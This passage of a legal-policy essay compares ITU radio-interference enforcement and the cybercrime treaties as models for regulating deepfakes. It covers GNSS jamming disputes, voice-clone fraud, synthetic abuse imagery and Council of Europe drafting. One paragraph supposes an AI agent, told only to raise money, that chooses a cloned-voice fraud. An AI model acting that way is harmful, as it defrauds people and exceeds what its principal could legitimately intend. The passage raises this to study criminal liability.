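Because the definition of harmful interference does not depend on content, the Soviet Union and the United States could propose nearly the same one in 1947. The ITU's constitution leaves content to national law and lets each state cut off private communications that offend its laws, public order or decency. Harmful deepfakes cannot be defined without regard to content, because the same technique can produce a satire or a fraud, and only the content and its use distinguish them. A labelling rule can be content-neutral, since a government can require the same mark on an AI-made dragon and an AI-made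 president. Loss of trust is also a largely content-neutral harm, because any convincing fake, even a harmless one, gives people another reason to doubt real recordings.

The radio treaties make one relevant exception to their neutrality about content. Under Article 47 of the ITU constitution, states agree to take steps against false or deceptive distress, urgency, safety and identification signals, and to help one another find the stations that send them. States have accepted this rule even though they would never agree on what is politically true.

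Two radio stations on the same channel spoil each other's signals, but the harm from a deepfake is rarely mutual. A man who posts a sexual deepfake of a woman loses nothing when she is hurt. Loss of trust in recordings is more evenly shared, because a government whose citizens doubt every recording will struggle to convince them with a genuine one. But the maker of a fake gets all the benefit and bears only a tiny part of this loss, and a government at war may want its enemy's public to distrust what it sees.

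Of the conditions that help the radio treaties work, scarcity is the one synthetic media most clearly lacks. The ITU's constitution calls radio frequencies and satellite orbits "limited natural resources", and two nearby stations often cannot share a frequency. Any number of images can circulate without using up a channel, so their makers need no allocation, and a treaty body cannot offer them a protected one in return for good behaviour. Regulators also cannot divide and license public trust as they do frequencies, though it may be limited in a looser sense.

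The analogy is most promising if it covers only labels and leaves the punishment of deepfakes to criminal law. Companies that make image generators and cameras or run social media platforms all benefit if they can read one another's labels. Their incentives resemble those in the first table, except that they gain by choosing the same format instead of different channels. Software that checks signed metadata relies on a list of trusted signers, and companies have a reason not to misuse their signatures because they could be removed from it. States could extend the logic of Article 47 to forged labels, much as they already act against false station identification. They could also follow the compromise on household appliances, with strict duties for large providers and lighter ones for people who run a downloaded model at home.

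This argument has a serious weakness. A radio station that ignores the plan risks losing its own listeners, whereas an unlabelled image looks as good as a labelled one and may deceive people better. A company that labels everything could lose customers to a rival that does not. Fraudsters want the checks to fail, so they gain by breaking a labelling rule, as a jammer gains by breaking the radio rules. A treaty modelled on radio could therefore be followed mainly by companies that already want to be identified.

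## When a state keeps interfering: the enforcement record of the radio treaties

Article 15 of the Radio Regulations gives governments a way to complain about interference from abroad. Every stage of the process depends on the cooperation of the government whose stations cause the interference, so it works best when that government did not intend the interference.

### From a complaint to the Board

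If an Italian station drowns out a Croatian one on the Adriatic coast, Croatia's radio authority first works out where the signal comes from, with help from other countries' monitoring stations where needed. It then sends the details to the Italian authority, which must acknowledge them as soon as possible but does not accept responsibility by doing so. If the interference affects a safety service, such as air navigation, the Italian authority must also investigate promptly, fix the problem and reply.

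If the two authorities can't settle the matter, Croatia can take it to the Radiocommunication Bureau, the ITU's permanent radio office in Geneva. The Bureau investigates, recommends a remedy and arranges meetings. For shortwave signals, which may have travelled thousands of kilometres, the Bureau can also ask monitoring stations in several countries to help find the source. Each station measures the direction of the signal, and the source lies where the lines cross. This takes at least three stations listening at the same times for three weeks, according to ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026).

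Unresolved disputes go to the Radio Regulations Board. The ITU's member states elect its twelve part-time experts, who do not represent their own countries. The Board usually meets three times a year, in private. It tries to decide unanimously and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority. It usually publishes its decisions within two working days, and a government that disagrees can appeal to the next world conference, according to the ITU's page about the Board. The Bureau received 460 reports of interference or other breaches in the period before the Board's March 2026 meeting, and the Board discussed only a handful of disputes.

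Publicity is the Board's main form of pressure. Since 2022, a government that suffers interference has been able to ask the Board to publish the details of its case online. Jordan asked in November 2024, during a dispute with Israel, but the Board thought it was too early to publish.

### What the Board cannot do

The Board cannot fine a government, seize a transmitter or impose any other sanction. Iran has complained since 2023 that people on its territory use Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, without a licence. In March 2026 the Board found that Norway, one of the two countries that registered the system, was breaking the rules, and it urged Norway and the United States to have the terminals in Iran switched off. It refused Iran's request to suspend Starlink's frequencies because no rule allowed it. The United States argued that the Board had exceeded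 its mandate even without suspending them. Many Iranians use Starlink to get round state censorship, so by applying the rules neutrally the Board sided with the government that censors them.

Arbitration is the only remedy that produces a binding decision. Article 56 of the ITU constitution allows it when governments have not settled a dispute by negotiation or another agreed method. Each side appoints an arbitrator and those two choose a third, so the accused government can stall the case by appointing nobody. An optional 1992 protocol prevents this by letting the ITU's Secretary-General make the appointment. Jakhu, in *Dispute Resolution under the ITU Agreements*, counted 64 parties to the protocol in 2010 and reported that no government had ever used either form of arbitration. His list included Italy and three of the countries that complain about Italian radio stations, Malta, Slovenia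 and Switzerland, so those three could have forced Italy into arbitration. Russia, China, Iran, Cuba, Israel and the United States were not on the list.

Member states have shown little interest in a stronger system. In its June 2026 position for the ITU's governing conference in Doha, the Council of the EU expressed alarm about interference with satellite navigation. It asked the ITU for more technical expertise and assistance and said it preferred to make existing procedures work.

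### Military radio

Article 48 of the ITU constitution requires military stations to avoid harmful interference only "so far as possible", and in practice the government that runs the station decides what is possible.

The exemption also puts the transmitter out of reach of the officials who answer complaints. On 12 March 2026 Lithuania's radio authority met its Russian counterpart online to discuss the jamming of satellite navigation. The Russian officials said that military installations, covered by Article 48, might be the cause. They added that a separate authority set the power and duration of the signals, and that talks between ministries would take three to six months.

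The Lithuanians answered that Article 48 does not exempt anyone from preventing harmful interference. The Board had taken a similar position in July 2025, holding that a war between two countries could not justify endangering the lives and infrastructure of others. The Board relies on Article 45, which forbids harmful interference by all stations, "whatever their purpose". On this reading, Article 48 does not make it lawful to jam a neighbour's airspace, though a government can still use it as an excuse for delay.

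Delegates to the 2023 world conference could have settled the point when they adopted Resolution 676, on interference with satellite navigation. The RNT Foundation, an American group that campaigns on the weaknesses of GPS, complained in *ITU – ‘Nations jamming and spoofing GNSS is OK!’* that the text "normalized" jamming. It conceded that a lawyer might see an implicit ban on jamming outside one's own borders, but thought that governments plainly did not.

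### Accident and neglect

In April 2010 the satellite operator Intelsat lost control of Galaxy 15, which drifted along its orbit with its relay equipment still on and passed close to other satellites that used the same frequencies. The operators avoided most of the disruption by sharing data and adjusting their own satellites and ground stations until Intelsat regained control in December. Everyone involved wanted the interference to stop, and the companies handled it largely among themselves.

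Interference that a state has neglected can end nearly as easily. France traced interference with its satellite Eutelsat 70B to Iraq, where pirates were relaying their own transmissions through gaps between the satellite's channels and degrading the lawful signals next to them. The Iraqi authorities did not answer France's reports, so France asked the Board for help. The interference stopped on 27 February 2026, after Iraq took action and before the Board had met to discuss it.

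Italian radio stations have interfered with broadcasts in neighbouring countries for decades. Private stations multiplied after the constitutional court ended the state's monopoly on local broadcasting in 1976, and many use FM frequencies without the coordination with neighbouring countries that a 1984 regional plan requires. Croatia has filed some 11,700 interference reports. France, Malta, Slovenia and Switzerland have also complained, and the Radio Regulations Board has repeatedly urged Italy to shut down the offending stations.

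The Italian government does not benefit from the interference with Croatian radio, but stopping it means taking frequencies from Italian broadcasters, who can go to court. Italy first planned to pay them to give up their licences voluntarily. The scheme was worth 20 million euros in November 2025, according to ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 100th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2025), but Italy had dropped it by March 2026.

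In January 2026 the Bureau's director wrote to Italy's foreign minister. A department of another ministry replied with the unexpected news that the European Commission had opened an infringement procedure, which can end in heavy fines, and that Italy had sent the Commission a detailed plan to eliminate the interference through binding measures. The Board had to ask Italy for the details. Its members welcomed the plan, though one regretted that it had taken so long and come only after pressure from the Commission. In March Italy's neighbours were still reporting no improvement.

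### Interference as policy

The United States set up Radio Martí in 1985 and TV Martí in 1990 to bring Cubans news that their government suppressed. Cuba jammed both. It also complained to the ITU about the television signal, which came from a balloon moored above the Florida Keys. In 1990 the Board's predecessor found that TV Martí broke a rule that limits the power of such stations to what they need to serve their own country. The United States kept broadcasting, later from aircraft. The 2007 world conference declared that a station on an aircraft that broadcasts only to another country, without its agreement, does not conform to the Radio Regulations. The flights continued until American budget cuts stopped them in 2013, and Cuba also continued its jamming.

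Iran's case began in 2009, the year of its disputed presidential election. Jammers beamed signals at Eutelsat satellites that carried the BBC's Persian television channel and the Voice of America. Jamming a satellite directly can disrupt a channel in every country the satellite serves, while jamming on the ground disrupts reception only nearby. France, which had registered the satellites, complained. In March 2010 the Board said the signals appeared to come from Iran and urged its government to find and stop them. The jamming resumed repeatedly over the next few years.

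Satellite navigation is especially easy to disrupt because its signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. A jammer drowns them out, while a "spoofer" sends imitations that make a receiver calculate the wrong position. On 6 November 2024 Estonia asked the Bureau for help after aircraft and ships reported trouble, and its measurements placed the source in Russia, according to the Administration of the Republic of Estonia's *Harmful interferences to GNSS system* (2024). A joint letter from the Baltic states, in the files of Estonia's regulator, the Tarbijakaitse ja Tehnilise Järelevalve Amet, states that Lithuania had received no reply from Russia and Estonia only acknowledgements.

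ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service* collects the Board's decisions on such cases. In the Baltic dispute, the Board's findings became firmer over time, but its requests changed little.

| Board meeting | What the Board found | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Jamming and spoofing in several regions directly break the Radio Regulations | All states concerned should reply promptly and cooperate |
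| March 2025 | Measurements place the source in Russia | Russia should stop at once and report by the next meeting |
| July 2025 | Russia interferes deliberately, to protect its infrastructure | Russia should stop at once and answer its neighbours' reports |
| November 2025 | The interference persists | Russia should stop at once; the Bureau should help arrange meetings |
| March 2026 | The interference has spread, including to mobile phone networks, and severely affects safety services | Russia should solve the problem at once and meet Estonia and Latvia too |

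The process did have some effect. Russia had ignored many of the early reports, but at the meeting with Lithuania it no longer disputed the source of the interference. It said it had to protect nuclear power stations and other sites from threats that use satellite navigation, and that the interference could not end until those threats ended.

The jamming continued through 2026. *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country's North Coast* (Parsonson, 2026) reported major disruption on 63% of days in August along the coast, which borders the Russian region of Kaliningrad. The six months Russia had mentioned ran out in September. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reported that two large waves hit the region that month and that a Finnair flight had to break off its approach to Kuopio, Finland, and land from another direction. A Danish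 naval officer mostly blamed Russia for the wave over Stockholm, while an analyst traced it to a ship with its tracker off. Both could be right, but it is harder to hold any government responsible for jamming from a moving, unidentified ship.

Israel's case ended differently. In 2024 Jordan complained that signals from west of its border were interfering with satellite navigation, and Egypt later complained too. In March 2025 Israel was still saying it could find no matching source on its territory. The Bureau brought the three governments together on 10 July, and Israel promised to transmit only against an imminent and verifiable threat to life or critical infrastructure, for no more than fifteen minutes at a time. By November nobody had complained again. The Board credited the cooperation of all three governments. Israel may also have had less need to jam, since its twelve-day war with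 Iran had ended about two weeks before the meeting.

A government can also deny that the interference exists. Britain says that signals from China disrupt the BBC's shortwave broadcasts. China says that its own monitoring detected only the BBC, and it has asked for more evidence. Britain sees no point in a meeting until China admits the interference, and China will not accept preconditions. An international campaign in 2021 detected interference on about 70% of the frequencies it monitored, but China calls the results irrelevant because the BBC now uses other frequencies. In March 2026 the Board noted that the reports conflicted and asked both sides to exchange more information.

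### What predicts a settlement

It is better to ask in advance what a government would have to give up by stopping the interference than to call a case "policy" merely because it drags on, which is circular. Iraq lost nothing by shutting down pirates. Italy has to confront its own broadcasters, so it has moved only under threat of a fine. Russia would have to give up a defence against drones during a war, and it has not done so. Israel settled because it could keep that defence for emergencies. By this measure, what a government would lose matters more than whether it acted deliberately, although deliberate interference usually serves a purpose it is reluctant to abandon.

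The ITU's findings have the most effect when a state would lose little by stopping the interference. Its government either learns something from them that it did not know or is embarrassed to do nothing. Embarrassment alone has rarely been enough when a state would lose a lot by stopping.

### A similar board for synthetic media

If states created a technical board for synthetic media, it could establish that a "nudification" app operates from a certain country, or that a company's image generator omits the labels the company promised. A government that had not looked into the matter might then act quickly, as Iraq did. If it had to confront a large domestic company, progress would probably be as slow as Italy's. A government that makes political deepfakes itself would deny the findings or say that its security required the deepfakes.

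Such a board would also have a harder job than the ITU's. A jammer works only while it is transmitting, so monitoring stations can take bearings on it for weeks. A deepfake can do its damage in an afternoon, and no one can take a bearing on a copied file. States would probably also want an exemption for their armed forces and intelligence services, which are among the most likely makers of political fakes. The Israeli settlement suggests that drafters should at least limit the purposes and duration of exempt activity, because a phrase like "so far as possible" lets the state that benefits decide how far the exemption extends.

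Supporters of such a board could reply that it would not need its own powers because others could act on its findings. The Iranian case partly supports this. The EU and the United States sanctioned Iran's state broadcaster or its head in 2012 and 2013, partly for other abuses, and Eutelsat stopped carrying its channels. In early 2014 the United States suspended some of its sanctions in return for Iran's promise that no harmful satellite interference would come from its territory. The Board's finding had helped to document the jamming, but Iran made this promise when it stood to gain relief from sanctions.

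The same approach has achieved less against Russia. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned a Russian electronic warfare unit in Kaliningrad over the jamming. The Board called the interference deliberate that same week, so European governments evidently did not need to wait for its finding. The assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, condemned both Russia and North Korea for interfering with satellite navigation, according to Coordinates' *News Update*. Russia was already under heavy sanctions over Ukraine, and further penalties probably did little more to discourage the jamming.

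Outside pressure has worked better on Italy, because Italy belongs to the EU and the EU's court can fine it. A board for synthetic media would therefore be most useful where a regulator or trading partner already has power over the country or company concerned. It would need to publish evidence that those authorities could use, such as the name of the service, the dates and the test results, because a general finding that a country had failed to cooperate would give them little to enforce.

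## Shared offences: what the cybercrime treaties outlaw and how synthetic media fits

Evidence about who made a deepfake is little use to a prosecutor unless the act is a crime in the country that could punish it. The cybercrime treaties, unlike the radio treaties, work through criminal law, so how much they help in a deepfake case depends heavily on which acts their parties have agreed to outlaw.

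### How a treaty makes criminal laws match

The Budapest Convention requires each party to "establish as criminal offences" under its own law the acts the convention describes. A state whose law already covers an act need not change its law on that act.

Most of the offence articles describe an act, such as altering computer data, and sometimes a result, such as a loss of property. The person must have acted "intentionally" and "without right", a phrase that protects people with permission or a legal defence, such as a tester a company hires to break into its own systems. Some articles also give parties options, such as punishing computer forgery only if the forger had a dishonest purpose.

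The Budapest Convention covers attacks on computers and data (Articles 2 to 6), forgery, fraud and child abuse material (Articles 7 to 9), and copyright infringement (Article 10). The UN Cybercrime Convention repeats most of these offences in similar words, but leaves out copyright and adds the grooming of children, the sharing of intimate images without consent, and the laundering of criminal proceeds.

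Matching laws matter mainly because of dual criminality, the rule that protected Onel de Guzman from extradition. Police in many countries also can't search a home over something that is legal there. Two parties can count on having only the treaty's minimum offences in common, minus whatever either has opted out of. If the man in state X shares a sexual deepfake of the woman in state Z, and state X punishes only the sharing of real photographs, state Z's stricter law will do little for her unless he travels.

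Penalties affect cooperation too. The Budapest Convention leaves the length of sentences to its parties, but its extradition article normally applies only if both countries punish the offence with a maximum of at least a year in prison. The UN convention requires parties to help with evidence of crimes outside its own list only if those crimes are "serious", meaning they carry a maximum of four years or more. Many laws on intimate images set a lower maximum. The American federal offence, for example, carries up to two years when the victim is an adult.

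Three kinds of deepfake fare very differently under the two texts:

| | Budapest Convention | UN Cybercrime Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice in a fraud | Probably forgery, possibly fraud | Fraud |
| Fully synthetic child abuse image | An offence, unless the party has opted out | An offence, unless the party limits its law to existing children |
| "Nudified" picture of an adult | No offence | Doubtful, and only if someone shares it |

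### A cloned voice in a fraud

Suppose fraudsters clone a finance director's voice, call an employee over the internet and persuade her to send money to their account. Article 8 of the Budapest Convention makes it a crime to cause someone a loss of property by "any input, alteration, deletion or suppression of computer data", or by interfering with a computer system, in order to gain dishonestly. The loss and the dishonesty are clear here. But the drafters were thinking mainly of people who trick machines, for instance by feeding false entries into a bank's payment system, because ordinary fraud law already covered tricking people. Here the employee made the transfer and the bank's computers worked normally. A prosecutor could argue that the synthetic voice was false data and that the loss followed from it. The defence would answer that the fraudsters used the data to deceive a person, not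 to manipulate a computer.

The forgery offence in Article 7 fits better. It covers entering or altering data to produce inauthentic data, with the intent that others act on it "for legal purposes" as if it were authentic. According to the convention's Explanatory Report, the deception must at least concern who issued the data, whether or not the content is true. A cloned voice deceives the listener about who is speaking, and an instruction to pay has legal consequences, so the recording probably qualifies.

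The UN text removes most of the doubt. Article 13 repeats the two methods in the Budapest fraud article and adds a third, which is using a computer system for "deception as to factual circumstances" that causes a person to do something they otherwise would not do. The call to the employee fits this description almost exactly.

The difference matters less in practice because almost every country can already punish the call as ordinary fraud, and dual criminality is seldom a problem.

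### A fully synthetic child abuse image

Article 9 of the Budapest Convention covers pornographic material that depicts a minor, a person who appears to be a minor, or "realistic images representing a minor". The Explanatory Report says that realistic images may be altered pictures of real people or images "generated entirely by the computer". The convention therefore covered fully synthetic material in 2001, long before people could generate it from a text prompt.

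The weakness is that a party can reserve the right not to apply the article to realistic images, to people who only appear to be minors, or to procuring and possessing the material. The United States, where several of the largest makers of image generators are based, used this option when it ratified in 2006, accepting the wider definitions only as far as its Constitution and federal law allow. In 2002 its Supreme Court had struck down, on free speech grounds, a ban on realistic images made without real children. American prosecutors can still bring charges over synthetic images that are legally obscene, but that test is narrower than the treaty's. Peralta Gutiérrez notes that the definitions in some other countries also assume a real child, an issue that the Danish subscription case raised.

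AI has exposed another gap in the Budapest text, which makes producing the material an offence only if the producer intends to distribute it through a computer system. Someone who generates images at home for himself would commit only the possession offence, which parties may exclude. The UN convention does not require intent to distribute.

Article 14 of the UN convention covers visual material that represents "any person under 18 years of age", but allows a party to limit its law to material that represents "an existing person". This implies that the general rule includes children who do not exist, since there would otherwise be nothing to leave out. A state can therefore exclude fully synthetic images without making a reservation. Other governments may find this harder to notice than a reservation, because the exclusion is written into a national criminal code instead of being stated publicly.

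On 2 June 2026 the Cybercrime Convention Committee, where the Budapest parties meet, held a joint session with its counterpart for the Lanzarote Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty against the sexual abuse of children. The Council of Europe's *Joint statement on AI-generated or altered child sexual exploitation or sexual abuse* (2026) records their shared view that both treaties are technology-neutral and cover AI-generated material, whether it uses a real child's likeness or shows a child who does not exist. The treaties' investigative powers and cooperation rules therefore apply to such material as well.

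This mostly confirmed what the Explanatory Report had said twenty-five years earlier. It is still useful because interpreters of a treaty consider what its parties later agree it means, so a government will now find it harder to argue that AI material falls outside the text. The committees could not cancel any party's reservation, but they encouraged parties to review their reservations for realistic images, since AI has greatly increased the realism and quantity of the material.

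The committees also suggested that investigators prioritise material that depicts a real child, so that they can identify and protect the victim. This is sensible because police might otherwise spend weeks looking for a child who does not exist. For children who make or share such images themselves, as in Almendralejo, the committees recommended education, therapy or restorative justice, with prosecution as a last resort.

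### A "nudified" picture of an adult

The Budapest Convention has no offence that covers posting a fake nude of a colleague. Its forgery article requires an intent that the false data be considered or acted on as authentic for legal purposes, which the person posting the picture usually doesn't have. The convention's evidence powers still apply if a party's own law makes posting it a crime.

The UN convention is the first global treaty to require states to punish the sharing of intimate images without consent. Marotta and Madnick (2025), in *The UN cybercrime treaty and AI*, write that its Article 16 could extend to deepfake pornography, but the definition of an "intimate image" makes this doubtful. The image must be a visual recording of an adult, "made by any means", that is sexual in nature and shows the person's sexual parts or the person engaged in sexual activity. It must have been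 "private at the time of the recording", and the person must still have had a reasonable expectation of privacy at the time of the offence.

Suppose the app worked from a photograph of a clothed woman at a party, which she had posted herself. The software invented her naked body, so the only event a camera recorded was the party, which was not private. The words about privacy at the time of the recording make little sense for a scene that never happened.

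The phrase "by any means" supports a wider reading, because it suggests that the drafters did not care about the technique. The image is also presented as a picture of her, and people who see it will treat it that way. Her expectation of privacy could cover her body, so she may reasonably expect nobody to circulate pictures of it, accurate or invented. The article's purpose supports the wider reading too, since the humiliation can be much the same either way, and treaty interpreters must consider purpose along with the ordinary meaning of the words.

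The narrow reading is nevertheless more convincing. "By any means" describes how someone made the recording and does not remove the need for one, and the wider reading gives the words about the time of recording almost no effect. Face-swaps produce an even stranger result. If someone puts a woman's face on a private sex video of another person, the video is a recording of a private event, but the definition most clearly protects the person whose body was filmed.

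Even on the wider reading, Article 16 covers only sharing, so the treaty does not require states to punish someone who makes the picture and keeps it. A party may also require intent to cause harm, which might excuse someone who shared the picture as a joke or for money. If the person in the picture is a child, the article on child abuse material applies instead, and it does not require a recording of a real event.

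States may go further than the treaty, and many have. According to Peralta Gutiérrez, Mexico's Olimpia Law and Argentina's Law 27,736 treat sharing intimate content without consent, including AI-manipulated material, as a form of digital or gender-based violence. South Korea also punishes possession of sexual deepfakes. Two countries with such laws can satisfy dual criminality between themselves. A third country whose law covers only real recordings could probably ratify the UN convention without changing that law.

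### The suppliers of the tools

Both treaties make it a crime to supply tools, but only those designed or adapted primarily for hacking or other attacks on computers and data. Selling a "nudification" app or a voice cloner is not an offence under these provisions, however obvious the intended use.

The supplier could still be an accomplice, since both treaties also cover intentional aiding. Prosecutors would have to show that the supplier meant to help with a listed offence, and for nudified pictures of adults there may be no such offence. A company can be liable if someone in a leading position commits an offence for its benefit, or if poor supervision allows an employee to do so. These rules don't clearly cover a general-purpose service like Grok.

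Some governments have noticed the gap. In answers to the Council of Europe's January 2026 questionnaire, Slovakia suggested rules on service provider liability, and Slovenia proposed examining AI systems built specifically for malicious purposes. The joint statement of June recommends holding providers accountable when their tools enable people to produce child abuse material and lack reasonable safeguards. The EU has dealt with "nudification" apps through its market rules instead.

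### Seventy incidents and the UN text

Marotta and Madnick selected more than 70 cases from 2023 to 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. They sorted the cases by type and matched them with articles of the UN convention.

Deepfake and synthetic media scams made up 33% of the sample, and impersonation and fraud with AI another 18%. Malicious uses of AI tools, such as improving ransomware, accounted for 11%. Child abuse material and sextortion made up only 6%, but together with sexual deepfakes they dominated the Council of Europe's survey of offences known to the authorities. The database does not depend on what the police investigate, so the difference supports the suspicion that many frauds never become criminal cases.

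Marotta and Madnick scored the convention out of twelve for each type of incident, giving up to three points each for how common the incidents were, how well the articles covered them, how many countries they involved and how complex the challenges were. The convention scored ten for both deepfake scams and child abuse material, so they rated it "highly effective" against them.

The score does not measure effectiveness, because three of its four parts describe the problem. If deepfake scams became more common and spread to more countries, the convention would appear to work better against them. The points for legal coverage are more informative. Child abuse material received three; deepfake scams, impersonation and phishing received two each; and harmful chatbot outputs received one. Reading the articles directly gives a similar result, except that the scam category combines cloned voices,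 which the fraud article plainly covers, with false videos meant to sway public opinion, which it does not.

Marotta and Madnick also argue that AI systems increasingly act without direct human initiation, whereas the treaty's offences are written for a person whose intent a court can establish. The three deepfakes in the table fit the offences fairly easily, because someone chose the victim and asked for the picture or the voice. A harder case would be a person who told an AI agent to raise money and left it to choose the method, which turned out to be a cloned voice. A court would then have to ask what the person knew the agent was likely to do. That is difficult, but judges already face a version of the problem when a manager gives an employee a target and avoids asking about methods.

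### What European governments want

The January questionnaire went to the nineteen national delegations in the Council of Europe's working group on AI and criminal law, and sixteen replied. Asked how far existing international instruments address criminal conduct involving deepfakes, one state answered "to a large extent", eight "to some extent", five "to a limited extent" and two "not at all". The answer "not at all" is hard to reconcile with Article 9 of the Budapest Convention. Several delegations wanted a closer analysis of the gaps before anyone drafted a new text.

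The questionnaire then listed possible uses of deepfakes and asked whether a new instrument should address each of them. Peralta Gutiérrez reports the answers, which do not add up to sixteen for any of the uses:

| Use of deepfakes | Yes | No | Undecided or conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content without consent | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Child abuse material, including simulated minors | 12 | 2 | 1 |
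| Grooming children or human trafficking | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Fraud, scams and impersonation | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Fabricating evidence in criminal proceedings | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Serious harm to honour, reputation or image | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Misleading the public in ways that seriously affect democracy, public order or security | 8 | 3 | 4 |

Support seems to depend more on how alarming a use is than on how poorly the law covers it. Synthetic child abuse material, which existing treaties address most fully, received as many votes as sexual deepfakes of adults, which they hardly address at all. The two uses at the bottom of the table raise the most obvious questions about free speech. The Dutch delegation warned against reading too much into the answers because the form allowed only yes or no, and its own "no" could mean that a topic needed clarification.

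The delegations showed less support for the provisions that make cybercrime treaties work. Seven wanted provisions on digital evidence and seven on international cooperation, while four wanted investigative measures and four wanted cooperation with online platforms. Ukraine proposed mandatory labelling of AI-generated content and rules on compensation for victims.

Twelve states supported some kind of international instrument. Germany and the United Kingdom opposed any, and two states did not answer. Three states chose a convention, four an additional protocol to an existing convention, and eleven a recommendation. There were more choices than states partly because Slovenia was open to all three. Only a convention or a protocol would oblige states to change their criminal law.

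### Technology-neutral offences or a specific instrument?

The Netherlands made the clearest case against a new treaty. Its criminal law is technology-neutral, so how someone produces content does not affect whether it is criminal. The Dutch delegation said the UN convention takes the same approach, since it already covers the relevant conduct and does not exclude deepfakes. Supporters of a new instrument should therefore show where the gaps are.

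Parliaments don't have to rewrite technology-neutral offences for each new tool, and courts don't have to decide whether a piece of software counts as AI. A law that punished only AI-made nudes would let off a man who produced the same picture by hand in an editing program. The failed "access devices" charge against de Guzman shows the risk of narrow drafting.

The United Kingdom saw no need for any instrument. It said that delegations had not agreed on the topic at their December 2025 meeting. It also pointed to existing texts, including the Budapest Convention and the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)2 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2026), which deals with accountability for technology-facilitated violence against women and girls. Norway had not found an urgent need either. It thought deepfakes were too narrow a subject for a convention, and suggested that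 non-binding guidance could be ready sooner and make it easier to work with platforms.

Britain's position is in tension with its domestic law. Parliament specifically outlawed making and requesting intimate deepfakes of adults, presumably because it thought the general law was not enough. If Britain needed these offences to protect its residents, victims there have an interest in other countries adopting similar ones.

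Supporters of a specific instrument can also point to the confusion in Almendralejo over whether a synthetic nude counted as pornography. Courts may eventually interpret existing terms to cover synthetic images, but criminal courts are rightly reluctant to do so against a defendant, and courts in different countries may interpret the terms differently. Some governments have written AI into their criminal codes. Peru, for example, treats its use in certain offences as an aggravating factor. Such a factor is harder to defend than an offence that fills a gap, because a fraudster who uses a cloned voice may then face a longer sentence than a skilled mimic who stole the same amount.

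How a treaty describes a harm matters more than whether it mentions AI. The fraud article in the UN convention covers a cloned voice because it refers to deception. The Budapest Convention covers sexual images of a synthetic child because it refers to realistic images. Article 16 of the UN convention is just as neutral about technology, but it refers to a recording, and a nudified picture doesn't record the nudity it shows.

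Negotiators could close that gap without naming AI by requiring states to punish the sharing, without consent, of any image that appears to show an identifiable adult naked or in a sexual act, however it was made. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 comes close, since it covers computer-generated depictions as well as real ones. Such a rule would meet the Dutch preference for neutral law and address the Dutch question about where the gap is. Fraud needs no new offence. For child abuse material, withdrawing reservations would probably achieve more than another treaty.

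### The draft Recommendation on deepfakes

A Council of Europe working group began with the whole subject of AI and criminal law, but decided in December 2025 that this was too broad for one legal instrument and narrowed its work to deepfakes. On 20 February 2026 a majority confirmed that the result would be a Recommendation, which advises member states without binding them.

Peralta Gutiérrez, the working group's expert, sketched its contents that month. The outline encourages states to make sure their criminal law adequately covers sexual deepfakes of identifiable people. It suggests they review their laws on fraud, and only invites them to examine whether existing offences are sufficient with regard to democratic processes. It excludes legitimate art, satire, journalism and research, and leaves open a later assessment of whether binding rules are necessary.

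The group examined a first draft online on 22 May. According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2026), the group kept the word "deepfakes" in the title, widened the scope from sexually explicit images to intimate ones, and agreed to mention the disproportionate effect on women and girls in the preamble. It also refined the passages on sentencing and possession. The wider scope could matter because many of the Grok pictures showed people in underwear or swimwear and might not have counted as sexually explicit.

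The group planned to go through a revised draft section by section in October, and its parent body, the European Committee on Crime Problems, scheduled a plenary for 24 to 26 November. No adopted Recommendation had appeared by early December 2026. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of all the member states, makes the final decision.

A Recommendation can still bring laws closer together if governments copy its definitions, and two countries that do so can more easily satisfy dual criminality. But governments are not obliged to copy them, and the text will create no duty to extradite anyone or hand over evidence. The Council of Europe adopted a recommendation on computer crime in 1989, and it took fifteen years for a binding treaty to take effect. At the same pace, a binding treaty on deepfakes would take effect in the early 2040s.

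## False and hostile content: where agreement stops

Only half of the delegations that answered the Council of Europe's questionnaire wanted a deepfake instrument to cover political deception. Governments have argued since the 1930s about whether a treaty should outlaw harmful messages as well as harmful acts, and in 1936 some of them tried such a ban for radio.

### The broadcasting treaty of 1936

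By the mid-1930s several European governments were using radio to stir up people in neighbouring countries. German stations attacked the Austrian government for months before Austrian Nazis tried to overthrow it in July 1934. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, called a conference in Geneva, where twenty-eight states signed a treaty on 23 September 1936, published as the *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1937).

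Each party promised to stop broadcasts from its territory that incited people to disorder in another party's territory, and to keep its stations from inciting war. Article 3 required each party to stop any broadcast likely to harm "good international understanding" through statements that the broadcaster knew, or should have known, were incorrect. If a station broadcast a false statement anyway, the party had to make sure the station corrected it as soon as possible, even if the error was discovered only after the broadcast.

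Governments had to carry out these duties by instructing their state broadcasters and writing suitable clauses into the charters or licences of other broadcasters, but the treaty did not require them to prosecute anyone. Like the radio rules on interference, it made each government control its own stations for the benefit of people abroad.

The treaty also settled who would decide what was false. If diplomacy failed, the dispute went to arbitration or a court, and as a last resort either side could take it to the Permanent Court of International Justice. Some signatories did not want to depend on this process. Belgium declared that the treaty did not affect any right it had to jam improper foreign broadcasts. Spain, two months into its civil war, reserved the right to stop hostile propaganda "by all possible means" if the procedure was too slow. The Soviet Union reserved a right to retaliate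 while a dispute was pending.

The governments whose propaganda caused the most alarm stayed out of the treaty. Italy withdrew its delegation just before the signing and Hungary withheld its signature, according to *Influence of Radio* (1936), a report in New Zealand's Poverty Bay Herald. Nazi Germany and Japan never joined, and neither did the United States. The treaty took effect in April 1938, and about twenty states had joined by 1940, but thirteen signatories never ratified it. Grandin wrote in *The Political Use of the Radio* (1939) that broadcasting "serves often to incite hatred throughout the world". The treaty could hardly have prevented this, because it did not bind the main offenders.

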